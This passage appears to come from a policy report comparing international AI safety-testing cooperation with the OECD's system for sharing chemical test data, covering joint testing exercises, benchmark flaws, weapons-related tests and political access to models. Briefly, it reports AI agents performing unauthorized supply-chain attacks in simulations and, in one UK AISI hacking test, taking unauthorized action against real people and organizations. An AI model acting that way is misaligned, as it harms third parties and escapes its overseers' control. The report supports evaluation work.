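The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out a task in several steps. Nine members took part, but the United States did not. Singapore gave two agents about 1,500 tasks to see whether they would commit fraud or leak private information. Two other models judged the agents' behavior and disagreed with human reviewers about 23 and 28 percent of the time, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The judge models were more lenient than the human reviewers in most languages. Two institutes could therefore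 get different safety scores from the same transcripts by using different judges.

The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran hacking tests on two models whose names they withheld (European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025)). They started from the same settings and then changed them. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report the effects:

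- *Temperature* (randomness) mattered mainly for one model. Its average score on one of the tests fell by about 39 percent as the testers raised the setting from 0.55 to 1.15, while the other model was much less sensitive.
- *The limit on text* hardly mattered. Doubling it from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words) produced almost no additional successes, though a more capable model might have made better use of the extra room.
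- *Repeated attempts* mattered a good deal. On one test, the models succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 49 and 57 percent of the tasks. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then leveled off.

Two institutes that each test a model once on the same task can get different results even if neither makes a mistake. If the model has a chance *p* of completing the task, the institutes will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is one half when p is 50 percent.

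The models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved another way, but the faults may have lowered the scores. Institutes that all used the same faulty setup would get matching but incorrect results.

### Shared practice in 2026

In February 2026 the network's members listed eight points of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state a test's purpose before running it, describe the test well enough for others to repeat it, check the quality of the results and report how uncertain the results are. The members had not agreed on how much information to share or how strictly to standardize reports. CAISI, the American member, called the consensus "preliminary" and said it would continue to advocate for U.S. interests in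 the network.

The members met in Seoul in July and completed NAAIMES's first guide, *Best Practice*. It advises evaluators to always score different models by the same criteria, but allows different prompts, because a prompt that suits one model can hide another's abilities. It also suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores to catch mistakes in setting up the model. This check is sensible, but an evaluator who treats the developer's score as the right answer may stop looking for errors once the two scores agree.

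UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Seoul meeting and the plans for further guidance, particularly on agents. It mentions no commitment by members to rely on one another's results.

### Which parts of MAD does AI have?

*A five-step roadmap* argues that standardized evaluations would make it cheaper for companies to operate across borders, even if some countries required them and others left them voluntary. It doesn't propose a duty to accept foreign results, and the comparison with MAD is this report's.

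MAD combines agreed test methods, a common standard for records, national inspectors, outside evaluation of those inspectors, and a rule that countries share data but judge it for themselves.

*National judgment* would be the easiest part to copy. If Japan's institute reported that a model had completed 18 of 60 hacking tasks, Canada could accept the count and still demand safeguards that Japan considered unnecessary. The network's guide already excludes the interpretation of results from its scope.

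*A common record standard* exists in draft form as the guide's recommendations on logs, versions and settings. The pilot showed how useful logs are when two teams disagree. But unlike GLP, the guide is not legally binding.

*National inspectors* are harder to find. A GLP inspector checks tests that somebody else ran, while the AI institutes work more like laboratories. UK AISI, for instance, ran its own simulations and found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models (UK AISI, September 2026). To copy Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD), governments would need officials to inspect the tests run by developers and their contractors, and different officials to inspect the institutes' own tests. The EU's AI Office is closest to the inspector's role because it can legally demand developers' records.

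The joint exercises are a partial equivalent of *evaluation of the inspectors*. Like proficiency tests for laboratories, they can expose a weak team or a bad setting. But the teams know that colleagues abroad will read the transcripts, so they probably take more care than usual. Under MAD, foreign experts also visit and watch inspectors at work in a laboratory.

### OECD reports from AI developers

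The OECD already collects safety reports from AI companies, but nobody could rely on them the way MAD members rely on each other's rat studies. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report by answering 39 questions from the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative, about how they test for risks, handle incidents and protect information. According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, the OECD's secretariat checks that a company has answered every question and that its links work, but doesn't assess the substance of the answers.

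By late November 2025, 24 organizations had submitted reports under the HAIP framework. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found that the reports ran from 9 to 60 pages and were hard to compare. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten also included information on specific models, and one focused on models. The paper recommended stronger verification, among other changes.

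The OECD secretariat doesn't check chemical studies or AI companies' answers. National inspectors check the studies, but no such inspectors check the answers. The answers also describe a company's general practices, so even a truthful report would not contain the test results that another country might want to accept.

### Tests with short lives

Of MAD's features, its stable test methods would be the hardest for AI evaluators to reproduce. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that researchers had not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She added that results vary for more reasons as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents.

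Good AI tests also become too easy quickly. When the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard math problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026, the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6 percent and that Epoch considered the test saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish between leading models. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026. The correction addressed errors in 42 percent of problems across all FrontierMath tiers.

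SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, had serious faults too. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and announced in February 2026 that at least 59.4 percent had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16 percent of the full set of 500. Models had also seen some of the problems in training. An institute could have run this test exactly as instructed, archived every transcript, and still reported a score that was too low because of the flawed checks or too high because the model remembered the answers.

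An OECD Test Guideline normally takes years to validate and agree on, but it can then remain useful for decades. Regulators accepted Tyl's BPA studies even though, according to her critics, the methods dated from the 1950s. The main international bodies for AI standards are also slow, typically revising a standard every five years, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). On that schedule, FrontierMath Tier 4 would have been saturated for almost four years before its first revision.

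### Fixed records and changing tasks

Countries could instead agree on how institutes run and record evaluations, and let the tasks change. Chemical safety testing already separates the two. GLP doesn't prescribe how many rats to use or which tissues to stain, so the OECD can change its test guidelines almost every year without rewriting the rules on raw data.

However, MAD members have to accept a GLP study only if the laboratory also used an agreed method. If AI institutes agreed only on record-keeping, a country could believe that a model had failed all 50 tasks and still object that they were the wrong tasks. Governments would therefore be promising less than they do under MAD. They would agree not to repeat an evaluation merely because a foreign institute had run it, but they could still ask for a better test. This would be useful because the institutes could skip arguments about what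 happened and concentrate on whether the test was good.

New tasks also make it harder to follow progress. Suppose a model scores 40 percent on this year's tasks and its predecessor scored 60 percent on last year's. The new model may be weaker, or the tasks may be harder. Institutes could find out by running the predecessor on the new tasks, as METR did with older models in January, if the developer still makes it available. If the predecessor scores 25 percent on them, the new model has improved.

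The network could keep a list of approved task sets, each with an expiry date, and remove a set early if leading models scored above 90 percent or an audit found too many faulty items. A technical committee could manage the list without waiting for ministers to approve changes, as the OECD's chemicals committee does with test guidelines. A set removed for being too easy might still be useful for testing weaker models from smaller developers, but a set with faulty items would need to be corrected first.

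### Weapons-related results

Governments have a strong interest in sharing tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon, but the questions and transcripts from these tests are the most dangerous to circulate.

DualChem, for example, contains 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. The company Scale AI developed it with CAISI, which had by then become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Scale tested about 30 models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly on average, and it keeps the data out of developers' hands, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Every extra copy would add to the risk of a leak. If ten institutes each held the questions and each had an independent 2 percent chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak would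 be

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18 percent

An institute could avoid making copies by running the test for the others. The American standards agency NIST started a program in July that works somewhat like this. It tests models on hidden data from several fields and gives developers their results but not the data (MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*).

Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) offers a precedent for keeping sensitive records in the country that produced them, since a laboratory's raw data usually stays in its archive and foreign regulators read the study report. But that report includes enough detail for their toxicologists to reach a different conclusion about, for example, liver damage in rats. If an American institute told its partners only that a model gave "no serious help" with biological weapons, they would be accepting its judgment along with its data. To judge for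 themselves, they would need officials with security clearance who could read the transcripts at the institute.

### Access between rival states

A government can also prevent foreign institutes from testing a model at all. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities considered them secure. In a letter that month, UK AISI cited Anthropic as saying that no organization outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

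The United States reversed the policy in October, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, and UK AISI began testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the arrangement would last, British AI minister Kanishka Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

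A pesticide company that wants to sell in the Netherlands has to submit its studies there, whatever the government of the laboratory's country prefers. UK AISI, by contrast, receives unreleased models under voluntary agreements. If the US government shut out foreign testers again, other countries would have to rely on American results or do without, and they would have no results of their own to offer in return. Shared results would then be more valuable to them, but they would have little power to insist on good records.

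China is not in the network. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* suggests that a group including China and the United States would be best suited to setting standards that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents, while like-minded countries could agree on safety thresholds. Mutual acceptance would probably have to begin among the like-minded countries too. Without seeing the transcripts, an American official would have little reason to accept a Chinese institute's finding that a Chinese model was safe, and a Chinese official would have the same doubts about an American finding.

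### Relying on one institute

The allegations against the German laboratory LPT showed how much MAD members depend on one country's inspectors. This dependence could be greater in AI, because many leading developers are American and the US institute would be the natural choice to test their models.

By November 2026 that institute, CAISSI, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The administration had been planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to two of the president's advisers (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). This is not evidence that anyone changed a test result, but foreign governments would need to know who could change one, and they can't check unpublished work.

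UK AISI, which NDTV Profit calls the best-funded agency of its kind, disclosed that agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorized action directed at real people and organizations. The disclosure is a reason to trust the agency's candor, but the incident suggests that funding alone doesn't keep a test under control.

Governments would be more likely to miss a dangerous ability if they relied on a single test. Suppose each institute has a 20 percent chance of missing it. If three institutes tested the model independently, the chance that all of them missed it would be 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. If two of them accepted the third's result instead, the chance would remain 20 percent. Real institutes aren't independent, because they share software, tasks and advice, so the benefit of more tests would be smaller. It would be greatest if each additional institute built its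 own harness and wrote its own tasks, but that would make the results harder to compare.

Many AI evaluations are much quicker to repeat than a two-year rat study, so institutes could accept one another's results by default and still repeat a random tenth of them, plus any test on which a major decision depended. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to begin with light testing and go deeper only if there is a reason to. An institute could follow that advice by rerunning a few dozen tasks from a foreign institute's evaluation, choosing them after that institute had submitted its logs.
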